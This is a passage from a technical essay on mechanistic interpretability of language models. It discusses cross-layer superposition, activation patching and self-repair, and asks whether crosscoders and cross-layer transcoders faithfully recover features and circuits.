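A toy network can show cross-layer superposition in isolation. Its inputs are d features, each 0 or 1 and mostly 0, and it has to compute the AND of every pair. With 1,000 inputs there are 499,500 pairs, but the network has only 1,000 neurons, so each neuron must help compute the AND of many pairs. Each neuron can add up a random subset of the inputs, subtract 1 and replace a negative result with 0. A neuron connected to both x_i and x_j then outputs 1 when those two inputs are on and the rest of its subset is off. Averaging the outputs of all the neurons connected to both gives "x_i and x_j", with some interference.

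All these neurons could sit in one MLP, but we instead assign each one to a random layer of a deep network. The neurons read their inputs from one subspace of the residual stream and write only to an orthogonal subspace, so no neuron affects what another reads. Each neuron therefore computes exactly what it would have computed in the single MLP, and the final outputs are the same.

The intermediate layers look different, though. Suppose ten neurons are connected to both x_i and x_j, two in each of five layers. When both inputs are on, the reading for this pair rises from 0.2 after the first of these layers to 1 after the last. If x_i and x_k are on instead, and x_k is connected to only two of the ten neurons, the final reading for x_i and x_j is 0.2, low enough to ignore. But if those two neurons are both in the first layer, the reading after that layer is 0.2 in either case, so we can't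 tell from it which pair is on. An SAE trained on the stream at this depth would probably find half-computed features that make little sense.

### Removing one layer, or both

Suppose two layers, A and B, each write 0.5 of a feature along the same direction. A later unit outputs 1 if the total is above a threshold and 0 otherwise. The table shows how much the unit's output drops after each removal.

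| Threshold | Remove A | Remove B | Sum of the separate effects | Remove both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

At a threshold of 0.4, either layer's 0.5 is enough to switch the unit on, so a researcher who removes one layer at a time concludes that neither matters. At 0.8, removing either layer switches the unit off, and the separate effects add up to twice the joint effect. The layers write the same values in both cases and only the threshold of the unit that reads them differs, so a mismatch between separate and joint effects depends as much on that unit as on how the layers store the feature.

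Restoring layers instead of removing them reverses the pattern. If we start with both layers removed and put one back, the unit switches on at a threshold of 0.4 but stays off at 0.8. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) describes the first case as an OR gate and the second as an AND gate. Removing one input at a time reveals both inputs to an AND gate but misses those of an OR gate, and restoring one at a time does the opposite.

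Automatic searches have the same problem. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) introduced a method that deletes connections one after another and keeps those whose deletion matters. On a small transformer with an OR gate, it recovered only one of the two inputs, because it could safely delete one and the other then became essential. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) compares deleting one connection into a component with deleting two. The damage is about the same for an AND gate, while a single deletion does little to an OR gate. If a component adds its inputs, two deletions do clearly more damage than one.

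Intervening on the residual stream after both layers have written avoids the miscount. The stream then holds the full 1.0, and setting it to 0 switches the unit off at either threshold, so the effect is 1. However, the result would be the same if A had written the whole 1.0 alone, so the intervention doesn't show which layers built the feature or how. The method also relies on intervening after all the writing and before any of the reading. If another layer adds 0.5 after the intervention, the total is back at 0.5, and a unit with a threshold of 0.4 stays on. A unit between A and B will already have read A's contribution.

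### What would tell the cases apart?

We can distinguish most of the possibilities by removing A's contribution and recording what B then writes. In the table, the total is 1 in every normal run.

| Arrangement | A writes | B writes | B writes once A is removed | Total left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A alone, and the feature persists | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A and B work in parallel | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
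| B amplifies what A wrote | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| B is a backup for A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B partly cancels A | 1.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |

A feature's growth over several layers is weak evidence of cross-layer superposition. Lindsey and colleagues saw such growth in many of their features and considered it consistent with cross-layer superposition, but they point out that one layer may produce a feature by itself and the next only amplify it.

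Even if B keeps writing its 0.5, that doesn't establish that the feature is spread across layers. Two layers might each compute the whole feature correctly and write it at half strength, which is duplication. But in the scattered AND network, the first layer's output doesn't distinguish some pairs from each other, and only the sum over layers does. A convincing demonstration would therefore show that the layers' contributions don't depend on one another, that each alone often gives the wrong answer, and that together they give the right one.

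To detect drift, one can instead learn the feature's direction at several depths and see whether swaps along the early direction stop working at the depth where swaps along a later one start to work. Lindsey and colleagues found that most feature directions in an 18-layer model were more stable than chance but still moved substantially, even where the feature stayed strong, so passive persistence can't fully explain how these features span layers.

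### Why causal tracing needed windows of layers

The best-known evidence that a model accumulates information over layers comes from Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They ran the 48-layer GPT-2 XL on 1,000 factual prompts, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". Adding noise to the subject's token vectors lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. They then restored activations from the noise-free run at chosen places and measured how much of the probability came back.

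Restoring the residual stream at layer 15, on the subject's last token, recovered 8.7 points. Restoring the output of a single MLP generally recovered almost nothing, so they restored ten neighbouring MLPs at a time. The best window recovered 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention at the same token. They concluded that the middle MLPs each add some information about the subject and that attention later copies the sum to the end of the prompt.

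That reading is plausible, but restoring a window of layers together can have a larger effect than the sum of restoring each layer alone for less interesting reasons. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) restored the same MLPs one at a time and added up the effects. The peak effects of restoring windows of three, five and ten layers were 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times these sums. They suggest that the layers in a window may perform a crucial step together, but restoring several layers at once may also just keep corrupted information from flowing between them.

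Part of the excess may come from measuring probabilities. Suppose only two answers are possible, the right one trails by 3 logits, and restoring each of two layers adds 1.5. The right answer's probability rises from 0.05 to 0.18 with one layer restored and to 0.50 with both. The joint gain is 1.7 times the sum of the separate gains, even though the layers' contributions in logits are additive. This can't explain all of the excess, since Zhang and Nanda typically found an excess of at least 20% across the metrics they tried, including one based on logits.

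Meng and colleagues also froze the later MLPs at their corrupted values. Restoring the lowest layers then no longer helped, but restoring higher layers still did. The early states evidently act through the middle MLPs, which is a serial relationship. The test doesn't show whether the middle MLPs work in parallel with one another.

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) changed facts by editing a single MLP, and conjectured that any of the middle MLPs could store a given fact equally well. But a successful edit to one layer doesn't show that the fact was originally stored there. In the two-layer example, an edit that makes A write 1.0 would work even though A had written only half before. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) found that causal tracing results did not predict which layers could be edited successfully.

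Researchers still intervene on windows of layers, but they interpret the results more cautiously. *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts* (2025) found only marginal effects from single layers, so it switched to 2 × 2 blocks of neighbouring states and avoided larger blocks because they might inflate the result. *Inside VLM Chart Reading* (2026), which traces how a vision-language model reads bar charts, treats a larger effect from a window as accumulated recovery, not as evidence that every layer in it does the same thing. Causal tracing supports gradual build-up across layers but doesn't show whether the layers amplify, duplicate or complete one another's work.

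### When later layers compensate

Removing a component sometimes lowers the logit of the right answer by less than the component's direct effect, which is the amount its output adds to that logit. If removing a head with a direct effect of 0.5 lowers the logit by only 0.2, later parts of the model have made up the other 0.3, which researchers call self-repair.

*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) measured how later layers compensate when an earlier layer is removed, using 1,209 factual prompts and a seven-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family. In one example, removing attention layer 18 increased the contribution of attention layer 20. For the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, later changes restored about 70% of the lost logit. Some of this came from attention layers that took over. The rest came from late MLPs, which normally lower the leading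 answer's logit and lower it less once that answer has lost support. The compensation occurred even though the model was trained without dropout, a method that switches off random parts of the network during training and that an earlier theory had proposed as the cause.

In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) removed single attention heads from several models on general text. Self-repair was common but incomplete, and it varied so much between tokens that some predictions improved after the removal. One cause is the final rescaling step, which divides the residual stream by a measure of its length. Removing a head's output usually shortens the stream, so this step scales up everything left in it, even if no other layer holds a copy of what was removed. The rescaling alone offset around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though Rushing and Nanda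 treat the figure as rough.

They also tentatively suggest that the stream may hold an estimate of the answer, and that each layer corrects whatever error remains. Several heads could then do the same job, and a later one would do it if an earlier one hadn't. But some basic heads, such as those that continue repeated sequences, don't seem to have replacements.

#### Backups or counterweights?

Papers from 2026 disagree about what the compensating parts do before any intervention. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses prompts like the one about Anna and Ben, where the model must name the receiver. In GPT-2 Small, three heads write the correct name. Removing all three lowers its lead over the wrong name by only 0.28 logits out of 2.57, because eight backup heads compensate. Removing the backups as well does 1.9 times as much damage as the separate removals added together.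 This is the pattern at a threshold of 0.4.

Gong and colleagues prove that, in the intact model, a completely dormant backup can be indistinguishable from a head that does nothing. They therefore score each head by

(effect of removing it once the main heads are gone) − (effect of removing it from the intact model)

A randomly chosen backup head outscored a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best measure taken on the intact model alone. When other sets of three heads that did similar damage were removed instead, the score no longer distinguished backups from other heads, so it depends on which heads are missing and not just on the amount of damage.

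Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that nothing switches on at all. They asked four chat models whether statements were true, and found one or two neurons in each that carried more than half of the verdict. Instead of deleting these neurons, they set the neurons' signal to a strength λ, where 1 is the normal value, −1 is the value from the opposite statement and 0 is halfway between. For a later unit r, they fitted the straight line

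E_r(λ) = own_r + γ_r λ

where E_r is what the unit contributes to the right verdict. A true backup would stay flat until the signal was nearly gone and then rise. Of the 81 later units they tested, 68 had a slope clearly different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted at three strengths also predicted the results at strengths left out of the fit, with an R² of 0.65 to 0.91 depending on the model. A negative slope means that the unit works against the signal all the time, so removing the signal also removes the opposition. In GPT-2 Small, on the same name task, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the line, and all seven were counterweights of this kind.

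The straight lines are good evidence for those units, but I doubt that counterweights explain all self-repair. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) measures where compensation comes from in GPT-2 XL. When ten heads are removed, the model recovers 0.97 logits, and 0.51 of these come from components other than the removed heads and the heads known to suppress the leading answer. When 20 or more are removed, these other components contribute at least twice as much as reduced suppression does. But their contribution is a net change over many components, some of which could be unidentified counterweights.

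Self-repair isn't cross-layer superposition on either account. A backup is redundant, since it can do the whole job without the component it replaces, and a counterweight writes the opposite of the feature. The main neurons that Ahmad and colleagues found are closer to cross-layer superposition. In Gemma 2 9B, the verdict depends mostly on one neuron in layer 28 and another in layer 33, and weakening both changed the later units more than weakening either one alone. But each neuron by itself separates true statements from false ones, so they look more like two copies of the feature than two parts of it.

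Some behaviours seem to have no compact backup. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) removed the circuit that four models use to tell living things from objects, then repeated the search on what was left and found almost nothing. The search could have missed a backup spread thinly over many connections.

#### Neighbouring layers that need each other

*Accordion* (2026) reports the opposite pattern, in which the separate effects add up to more than the joint effect. Its model runs a group of consecutive layers twice. The experiment removes the output of certain layers on the second pass and measures the rise in prediction error, in thousandths of a nat per token.

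| Layers removed | Sum of separate effects | Joint effect |
|---|---|---|
| 7, 8, 9 | 24.65 | 8.07 |
| 10, 11, 12 | 19.79 | 3.61 |
| 13, 14, 15 | 8.00 | 1.23 |
| 7, 11, 15 | 16.32 | 16.49 |
| 8, 12, 16 | 15.27 | 15.81 |
| 9, 13, 17 | 12.15 | 12.19 |

Layers four apart contribute almost independently, while neighbouring layers interact strongly. Removing just one of layers 10 to 12 does more damage on average (6.6) than removing all three (3.61), so a partly finished second pass is worse than leaving out that stretch altogether.

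This kind of mismatch could arise if several layers jointly compute a feature that a later component reads only above a high threshold. It could also arise from an ordinary chain in which each layer needs the previous layer's result. *Accordion* doesn't identify the mechanism. Recording what layers 8 and 9 write when layer 7 is missing would help distinguish the two explanations. Because the design is unusual, ordinary transformers may not behave the same way.

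### Matching SAE features between layers

Other researchers train an SAE at each layer and look for the same feature at the next. Lerner, Balcells and colleagues found that many features pass through from the previous layer, some are roughly logical combinations of earlier features, and some become more specialised (*Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*).

*Mechanistic Permutability* (2024) matches features by comparing the SAEs' weights, without running any text through the model. How well the matching works depends on how sparse the SAEs are, and matching becomes harder when more than about 100 features are active at once. The number of features that appear to persist across layers therefore depends partly on the SAEs used.

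Features that match well between adjacent layers seem to keep their meaning. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026), the automatic descriptions of strongly matched features had a similarity of 0.68, compared with 0.16 for weakly matched ones. But the strong matches were overwhelmingly features for single tokens, mostly names such as "Cruz" and "Matt", which need little reworking between layers. Matches can also be rare. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) found that only 2–3% of features in models trained on gene activity, rather than language, had a match in the next layer.

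These studies are evidence that features persist across layers, but they can't detect whether several layers compute a feature jointly. Matching by direction misses features whose direction changes between layers. It could also mistake the scattered AND for a persistent feature, because the neurons in every layer write the result for a given pair along the same output direction. The per-layer SAEs might then find matching features at all five layers, and the match wouldn't show that the early ones were unreliable.

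Dictionaries that span several layers also don't show by themselves whether a feature is computed across those layers. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) examined cross-layer transcoders for two small language models and found that features not aligned with any one neuron generally had more than 80% of their output weight in later layers. The later MLPs might be computing missing parts of those features, amplifying them, or just moving them to new directions.

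None of these studies demonstrates strict cross-layer superposition in a trained language model. The nearest known example may be the character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where several attention heads each supply part of a curve that none of them produces alone. But most of that curve is built within the first layer.

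## Can dictionaries trained across layers recover features and circuits?

Matching features between separately trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) can miss a feature whose direction changes from layer to layer. A crosscoder avoids the matching step because it is a single dictionary trained on several layers at once. Each feature has one strength shared across the layers and a separate direction in each layer. Crosscoders list features that persist across layers with fewer entries than separate SAEs do, but it is less clear that they find features several layers compute together. Circuits drawn with a related dictionary, the cross-layer transcoder (CLT), can also leave out steps that the model performs.

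### One strength, many directions

In the basic crosscoder of Lindsey and colleagues, the encoder adds up contributions from all layers, and a separate decoder for each layer turns the feature strengths back into activations:

f = ReLU(Σ_ℓ E_ℓ a_ℓ + b)

â_ℓ = D_ℓ f + b_ℓ

Here a_ℓ is the activation vector at layer ℓ and f is the list of strengths. Training minimises

Σ_ℓ ‖a_ℓ − â_ℓ‖² + λ Σ_i f_i (Σ_ℓ ‖D_ℓ,i‖)

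where D_ℓ,i is the vector that feature i writes at layer ℓ. Its length can differ between layers, and a length near zero means that the feature is absent there.

Lindsey and colleagues chose to sum the lengths in the penalty because this makes losses comparable with those of ordinary SAEs and is better at uncovering features specific to one layer. Suppose a feature writes a vector of length 1 at each of nine layers. The sum is 9, the same as the penalty for nine separate SAE features. If we instead concatenated the nine vectors and took the length of the result, the penalty would be √9 = 3, which would strongly favor features that spread over layers.

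Crosscoders come in three forms, which differ in what a feature reads and writes.

| Form | Each feature reads | Each feature helps to reconstruct |
|---|---|---|
| Acausal | All layers | All layers |
| Weakly causal | One layer | That layer and all later ones |
| Strictly causal | The residual stream at one layer | The MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones |

An acausal crosscoder can use activations from later layers to explain those in earlier layers, so it describes what is present in the model but not what produced it. The other two forms follow the order of the layers, and the last is the cross-layer transcoder (CLT).

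In 2024, Lindsey and colleagues trained an acausal crosscoder on all the layers of an 18-layer model and compared it with 18 separate SAEs. With the same total number of features, the crosscoder had a substantially lower loss. But each of its features has weights for all 18 layers, so a crosscoder takes as much compute to train as a set of SAEs with 18 times as many features in total. In large training runs, the crosscoder needed about twice as much compute as the SAEs to reach the same loss. The comparison favours the crosscoder much more if one counts the features needed to describe the whole model at once, because a feature that persists across layers then counts once instead of at every layer.

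Designs that used less compute lost some of these gains. When each feature covered only a window of neighbouring layers, the loss changed steadily with window size, so no size was obviously best. Weakly causal crosscoders needed three to four times as many features as acausal ones to reach the same loss.

Most features peaked at one layer and faded before and after it, often gradually. A smaller crosscoder, trained on the residual stream just before an MLP and on that MLP's output, suggests one reason why their directions drifted between layers. Its features fell into three clear groups: those present only before the MLP, only after it, or in both places. Features present in both places often had quite different directions in each, so the MLP seems to pass on many features with the same meaning but a new direction. A later layer that only relays a feature can therefore appear to help compute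 it, which is another reason for Lindsey and colleagues' caution about treating gradual growth as cross-layer superposition.

### Which layers does a feature depend on?

The evidence that crosscoder features span many layers comes from the lengths of their decoder vectors. *fmxcoders* questions that evidence with two measures. Norm coherence adds up the lengths and divides by the largest:

c_norm = Σ_ℓ ‖D_ℓ,i‖ / max_ℓ ‖D_ℓ,i‖

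With eight layers, it runs from 1, when a feature writes to only one layer, to 8, when it writes equally to all of them. Functional coherence has the same form but concerns what the feature reads:

c_func = Σ_ℓ S_ℓ / max_ℓ S_ℓ

S_ℓ is the average relative change in the feature's strength when the crosscoder receives zeros in place of layer ℓ. For example, if removing one layer changes the strength by 90%, removing another changes it by 30%, and removing each of the other six changes it by 10%, functional coherence is (0.9 + 0.3 + 6 × 0.1)/0.9 = 2.

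Crosscoders trained on eight middle layers of Pythia-410M had an average norm coherence above 7 and an average functional coherence of about 2. Their features therefore write to nearly all eight layers but take most of their information from one or two.

*fmxcoders* treats this as a failure, and its examples partly support this view. In a later version of the dictionary, the features with the highest functional coherence responded to concepts such as US states and cities (6.9) or verbs of advocacy (7.1). Those with the lowest (1.0) responded to digits, closing brackets and word fragments. Norm coherence was similar in both groups.

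But functional coherence can be low even when the model's features span many layers. If a feature persists through eight layers, an encoder can read it at one of them and the decoders can reconstruct it at all eight. Weakly causal crosscoders and CLTs do this by design, so they would always score 1. The result does show that decoder lengths, the usual diagnostic, are a poor guide to where a crosscoder gets its information.

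#### Shared weights and missing layers

The proposed remedy, the fmxcoder, has two parts. One is factorisation, which ties the weights for different layers together. In an ordinary crosscoder, each layer has its own independent encoder and decoder. In an fmxcoder, the encoder weight between coordinate j and feature i at layer ℓ is

E_j,i,ℓ = Tr(A_j B_i C_ℓ)

where Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The matrix A_j belongs to the coordinate, B_i to the feature and C_ℓ to the layer, and the decoder has the same form. Since all features share the layer matrices, a change that helps one feature at one layer also affects other features.

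For each token, the training procedure also masks each layer with 5% probability by setting its activations to zero, but the dictionary still has to reconstruct all eight layers. About a third of tokens lose at least one layer. A feature that reads from only one layer fails whenever that layer is masked, so training favours features that can read from several.

Functional coherence roughly doubled, to about 4, but only when both parts were present. Factorisation alone left it near 2. *fmxcoders* also tested how well the single best feature could classify texts in six tasks. The table gives the average F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 100.

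| Model | Separate SAEs | Crosscoder | Fmxcoder without masking | Fmxcoder with masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 65.7 | 67.6 | 78.3 | 73.5 |
| Pythia-410M | 65.0 | 47.4 | 74.3 | 68.1 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 64.6 | 47.0 | 78.4 | 71.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 64.8 | 51.2 | 81.9 | 73.0 |

Ordinary crosscoders did worse than separate SAEs on three of the four models, and fmxcoders did better than both on all four. Fmxcoders also had 25–50% lower reconstruction error than ordinary crosscoders, although separate SAEs reconstructed Gemma 2 2B's activations more accurately than fmxcoders did.

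The best scores come from the version without masking, whose features still depend on about two layers. The improvement in classification must therefore come mainly from the shared weights, not from reading more layers. Masking lowers scores by 5 to 9 points. In masking's favour, a language model judge classed 3,319 of the 16,384 features in Gemma 2 2B's masked fmxcoder as coherent concepts, compared with 405 for the ordinary crosscoder. *fmxcoders* warns that such a judge is not always reliable at separating concepts from surface patterns. Each result also comes from a single training run.

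Masking also favors features that the encoder can recover when any single layer is missing. Features that persist across layers meet this condition because the encoder can read them from the remaining layers, but masking does not particularly favor features that several layers compute in parts. High functional coherence is therefore evidence of persistence or redundancy, and the evaluation includes no intervention on the language model that could show joint computation.

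### From a list of features to a circuit

A crosscoder can be used to find which features are active on a token, but not how some features cause others. These causal links are hard to trace through an MLP because each neuron applies a non-linear function to the sum of its inputs. If one feature contributes 3 to a ReLU neuron and another contributes −2, the neuron outputs 1. On their own, the two features would produce 3 and 0, so their separate effects don't add up to their joint effect.

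*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) measured how much of an MLP's performance remains if we ignore such interactions, using a 33-million-parameter model that writes simple stories. For every neuron and token, the test kept only the feature with the largest contribution. In a middle layer, this preserved 10% of the performance that the full set of crosscoder features recovered. Adding a training penalty on all contributions except the largest raised the share to 63%. The dictionary trained with this penalty makes simpler circuits possible, but partly because the penalty favors them, so the model's own computation may not be equally simple.

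A transcoder deals with the MLP differently. Instead of reconstructing activations at one place, it predicts an MLP's output from its input, so its features take over the job of the neurons. A per-layer transcoder predicts the output of one MLP. A CLT lets each feature contribute to later MLP outputs too. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, define it by

a_ℓ = JumpReLU(E_ℓ x_ℓ)

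ŷ_ℓ = Σ_(k≤ℓ) D_(k→ℓ) a_k

where x_ℓ is the residual stream at layer ℓ, a_ℓ is the list of feature strengths and ŷ_ℓ is the predicted MLP output. JumpReLU sets values below a learned threshold to zero and leaves the rest unchanged.

#### The replacement model

Replacing every MLP output with the dictionary's prediction gives a replacement model. For an 18-layer model, a replacement with ten million features predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test excluded the easiest tokens by using only prompts on which the original was right but less than 80% confident. Small errors in early layers grow as later layers process them.

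To study one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore make a local replacement model. They add back the CLT's errors on that prompt as constants, and they freeze the attention patterns and the divisors in the rescaling steps at their original values. The output now matches the original exactly. The only non-linear steps left are the features' own thresholds, so the effect of an active feature s on the input to a later feature t is linear:

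A_(s→t) = a_s w_(s→t)

Within one token position, the direct part of w_(s→t) is the dot product of t's encoder vector with the sum of the vectors s writes at layers before t. The frozen attention heads add further terms. Each feature's input is the sum of these effects, which an attribution graph shows as arrows. The graph also includes error nodes for whatever the CLT did not predict.

#### An example: 36 + 59

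In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the attribution graph for 36 + 59 has one path for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the answer. On the first path, features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 activate a feature for that pair of endings, which promotes answers ending in 5. The other paths narrow the sum to around 92, and together the paths give 95. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for an ending in 6, the model confidently answered 98, changing only the last digit, as the graph would suggest.

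Features that detect pairs of endings are needed because a feature that reads two numbers directly cannot detect "the sum is 5" in one step. The input to such a feature is the sum of one contribution from each number, so its inputs for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 have the same total as its inputs for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. If the feature is active for the first two sums, which both make 5, it must also be active for at least one of the other two, neither of which makes 5.

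The features for numbers with particular endings each seem to cover one part of the period-10 circle that Kantamneni and Tegmark described. Ameisen and colleagues consider the two accounts compatible, though some features, such as one for numbers starting with 95, have no simple period.

Because the graphs hold attention patterns fixed, they can't explain why a head attends where it does. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later reaches "Aunt" again, the graph shows that the earlier "Sally" promotes a second "Sally". It omits the step in which a head finds the token that followed "Aunt" last time. The same limitation applies to line breaking, where attention heads compare the curve for the character count with the curve for the line width. An attribution graph can show the result, but not how the heads compare the curves. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) still lists frozen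 attention among the method's main limitations.

### Do cross-layer transcoders give better graphs?

Ameisen and colleagues use two scores for a graph. The completeness score is the share of the inputs to its nodes that come from features or tokens instead of error nodes, with more weight on influential nodes. The replacement score, which is stricter, is the share of the influence on the output that comes through paths starting at the prompt's tokens instead of at error nodes. The table gives example scores for dictionaries of ten million features. Its path lengths come from a different prompt than the other two columns.

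| Dictionary | Completeness | Replacement | Average path length |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLT | 0.80 | 0.61 | 2.3 |
| Per-layer transcoders | 0.78 | 0.37 | 3.7 |

The CLT also did better on average over a larger set of prompts. The two dictionaries are almost equally complete here, so most of the CLT's advantage in the replacement score probably comes from its shorter paths. If each step preserves 0.78 of the influence, about 0.40 remains after 3.7 steps. If each step preserves 0.80, about 0.60 remains after 2.3 steps. These values are close to the observed scores, but the calculation is rough because it mixes two prompts.

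This makes the replacement score a poor test of whether short paths are correct. A graph that wrongly left out a step would have fewer places for errors to enter, so its score would rise.

Training cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) is less of an obstacle than it was. Draye and colleagues trained a CLT with about a million features on Llama 3.2 1B in 17 hours on eight H100 processors. Their CLTs for this model and GPT-2 reach replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness scores of about 0.95. They tried training directly for a high replacement score, but the results were unstable.

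There is a good argument for letting one feature write to many layers. In many models, the norm of the residual stream grows from layer to layer, and normalization then shrinks the share of anything written early on. To keep a feature readable in later layers, the model has to keep amplifying it. With per-layer transcoders, each round of amplification appears as a new feature. On a prompt that pairs Zagreb with Croatia and then gives Copenhagen, the per-layer graph has a path of seven features that all represent Copenhagen. The cross-layer transcoder reduces them to features in the first layer. If the per-layer dictionary lacks any one of the seven, everything before it in the path also becomes untraceable.

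Ameisen and colleagues use the same prompt to show how a CLT could misrepresent the model. In the per-layer graph, the Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, after which Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforce each other over several layers. The CLT's graph shows none of this. If the original model contains the same loop, the CLT has left out part of its computation.

### The skipped step

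The objection applies to any computation with an intermediate result. If A causes B and B causes C, a CLT feature that detects A can write B at one layer and C at a later one, and the training objective can even reward this. The graph then shows A causing C directly, as if B played no part.

A small network with two layers makes the problem exact. It has four inputs, each 1 or −1, and determines whether a differs from b and c also differs from d. The first layer has four neurons:

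e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1)

g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

One of e and f is 1 if a and b differ, and one of g and h is 1 if c and d differ. The second layer computes ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1), which is 1 only if the two values in each pair differ.

A CLT can reproduce both layers on all 16 inputs with 12 features in the first layer and none in the second. Each feature is active on only one input. For instance, ReLU(a − b + c − d − 3) is active only when a and c are 1 and b and d are −1. This feature writes the outputs of e and g at the first layer and the final answer at the second. The CLT's predictions are perfect, but the real second layer reads only the first layer's results, not the original inputs.

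The CLT's sparsity penalty favours this arrangement. For each feature, it is

λ tanh(c ‖D_i‖ a_i)

where c here is a constant and D_i joins the vectors that the feature writes at all layers into one. This is the version with the discount for spreading, which Lindsey and colleagues had avoided in their crosscoder experiments. The table compares three ways to describe an input for which both pairs differ. All strengths are 1, each output has length 1 at right angles to the others, and the penalty is in the range where tanh is nearly a straight line.

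| Description | Active features | Cost with joined vectors | Cost with lengths summed by layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One feature each for e and g, then one for the answer | 3 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| One feature for e and g together, then one for the answer | 2 | 2.41 | 2.41 |
| One feature that writes e, g and the answer | 1 | 1.73 | 2.41 |

Going from the second row to the third removes the second-layer feature. This lowers the penalty by 0.68 if we use the length of the joined vectors, but not at all if we add up the lengths layer by layer. When features are strongly active, tanh levels off and every active feature adds about the same penalty, which favors the last row even more.

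A CLT trained on this network with enough sparsity pressure took this route, reproducing both layers without ever activating a second-layer feature. Per-layer transcoders, by contrast, recovered the real second step.

#### Signs of skipping in language models

The evidence from real language models is less direct because nobody has a complete list of the steps in one. In CLTs trained on GPT-2 Small, the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers. Per-layer transcoders trained together in the same way had similar numbers of active features at every layer. In Gemma 2 2B, the CLT features that explained the top answer were almost all in the first two layers, while the contributions of per-layer features grew roughly evenly with depth. Both patterns would appear if early features in a CLT replaced later ones.

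The choice of dictionary can change the explanation of a behaviour. The MIT software licence contains a list of verbs that includes "sell", and Gemma 2 2B can recite it. The CLT's graph suggests pure memorisation, with early features for particular tokens leading almost directly to the answer. The per-layer graph also contains late features that promote present-tense verbs, which have no counterpart in the CLT's graph. Suppressing these features made the model predict "selling" instead of "sell", and the features had a similar effect on the verbs in an invented licence that the model could not have memorised.

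The steering result is good evidence that the model has a general mechanism for verb forms and can use it here, but it doesn't show how much the mechanism contributes to normal recitation. Per-layer transcoders can also produce spurious intermediate features, so a disagreement between the two graphs doesn't prove the CLT wrong.

#### How serious is the objection?

A CLT that takes a different internal route from the network can also predict the wrong output. In the small network, let a be 2, b be −1, and c and d both be 1. The network's e is then 2 and its final output is 1, but the 12-feature version outputs 0. Even two circuits that agreed on every possible input could respond differently when we intervene between the layers, and predicting the result of such an intervention is one of the main uses of a circuit.

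Shortcuts also need many more features as a computation grows. With two pairs, there are four inputs for which both pairs differ, so four features can supply the answer. With ten pairs, there are 1,024 inputs for which all the pairs differ, so a shortcut needs 1,024 features, while the step-by-step version needs only 20 for the pairs and one for the answer. This should limit skipping in computations with many possible inputs. The limit is weaker for memorised text, where there may be only one input to recognise, and for larger dictionaries, which have more room for lookup tables.

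The most obvious fix is to sum the lengths layer by layer, as the original crosscoder did. The table suggests that this would remove the reward for skipping without penalising it, and in an informal trial on Qwen 3, the spread of active features over layers changed little. Limiting each feature to the next few layers would rule out long jumps, but two neighbouring steps could still merge.

### Testing a feature that writes to many layers

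Interventions could in principle show whether a CLT has skipped a step, but the usual kind often can't. A CLT feature writes at several layers, and adding its vectors at each of them during a run risks counting its effect twice. If the model's second layer causes part of what its third layer writes, changing the second already changes the third. Ameisen and colleagues avoid this by calculating the altered MLP outputs in advance for a chosen range of layers, holding the outputs at those values, and letting the model run normally after that range.

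Within that range, the method imposes the CLT's account of what each layer writes. Suppose we switch off the shortcut feature in the small network and hold both layers at the altered outputs. The intermediate values and the answer disappear together, as the CLT predicts, so the experiment seems to confirm the graph. If we alter only the first layer and let the second run, the answer still disappears from the real network, but the CLT predicts that it will remain. To test whether the CLT skips a step, we therefore have to end the range before that step.

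The available tests of cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) have produced mixed results. Over 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.72 between one feature's influence on another in the graph and the effect of removing the first feature from the original model. They held outputs fixed for three layers at a time, so the tests could have missed skipped steps within those layers.

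They also made the same changes in the local replacement model and the original model and compared the effects on later layers. One layer later, the effects were reasonably similar, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The effects diverged substantially over the following layers, especially in size. Per-layer transcoders had broadly similar cosine similarities, and in the largest dictionaries their errors grew slightly faster after several layers. This evidence suggests that CLTs aren't generally less faithful than per-layer transcoders, though an average over many changes could hide skipping in particular circuits.

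### Where open cross-layer transcoders put their weight

If CLT features mostly replaced the MLP at their own layer, much of what they write should go there. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* measures the share that goes elsewhere in two open CLTs, for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. For a feature that reads at layer ℓ, the share is

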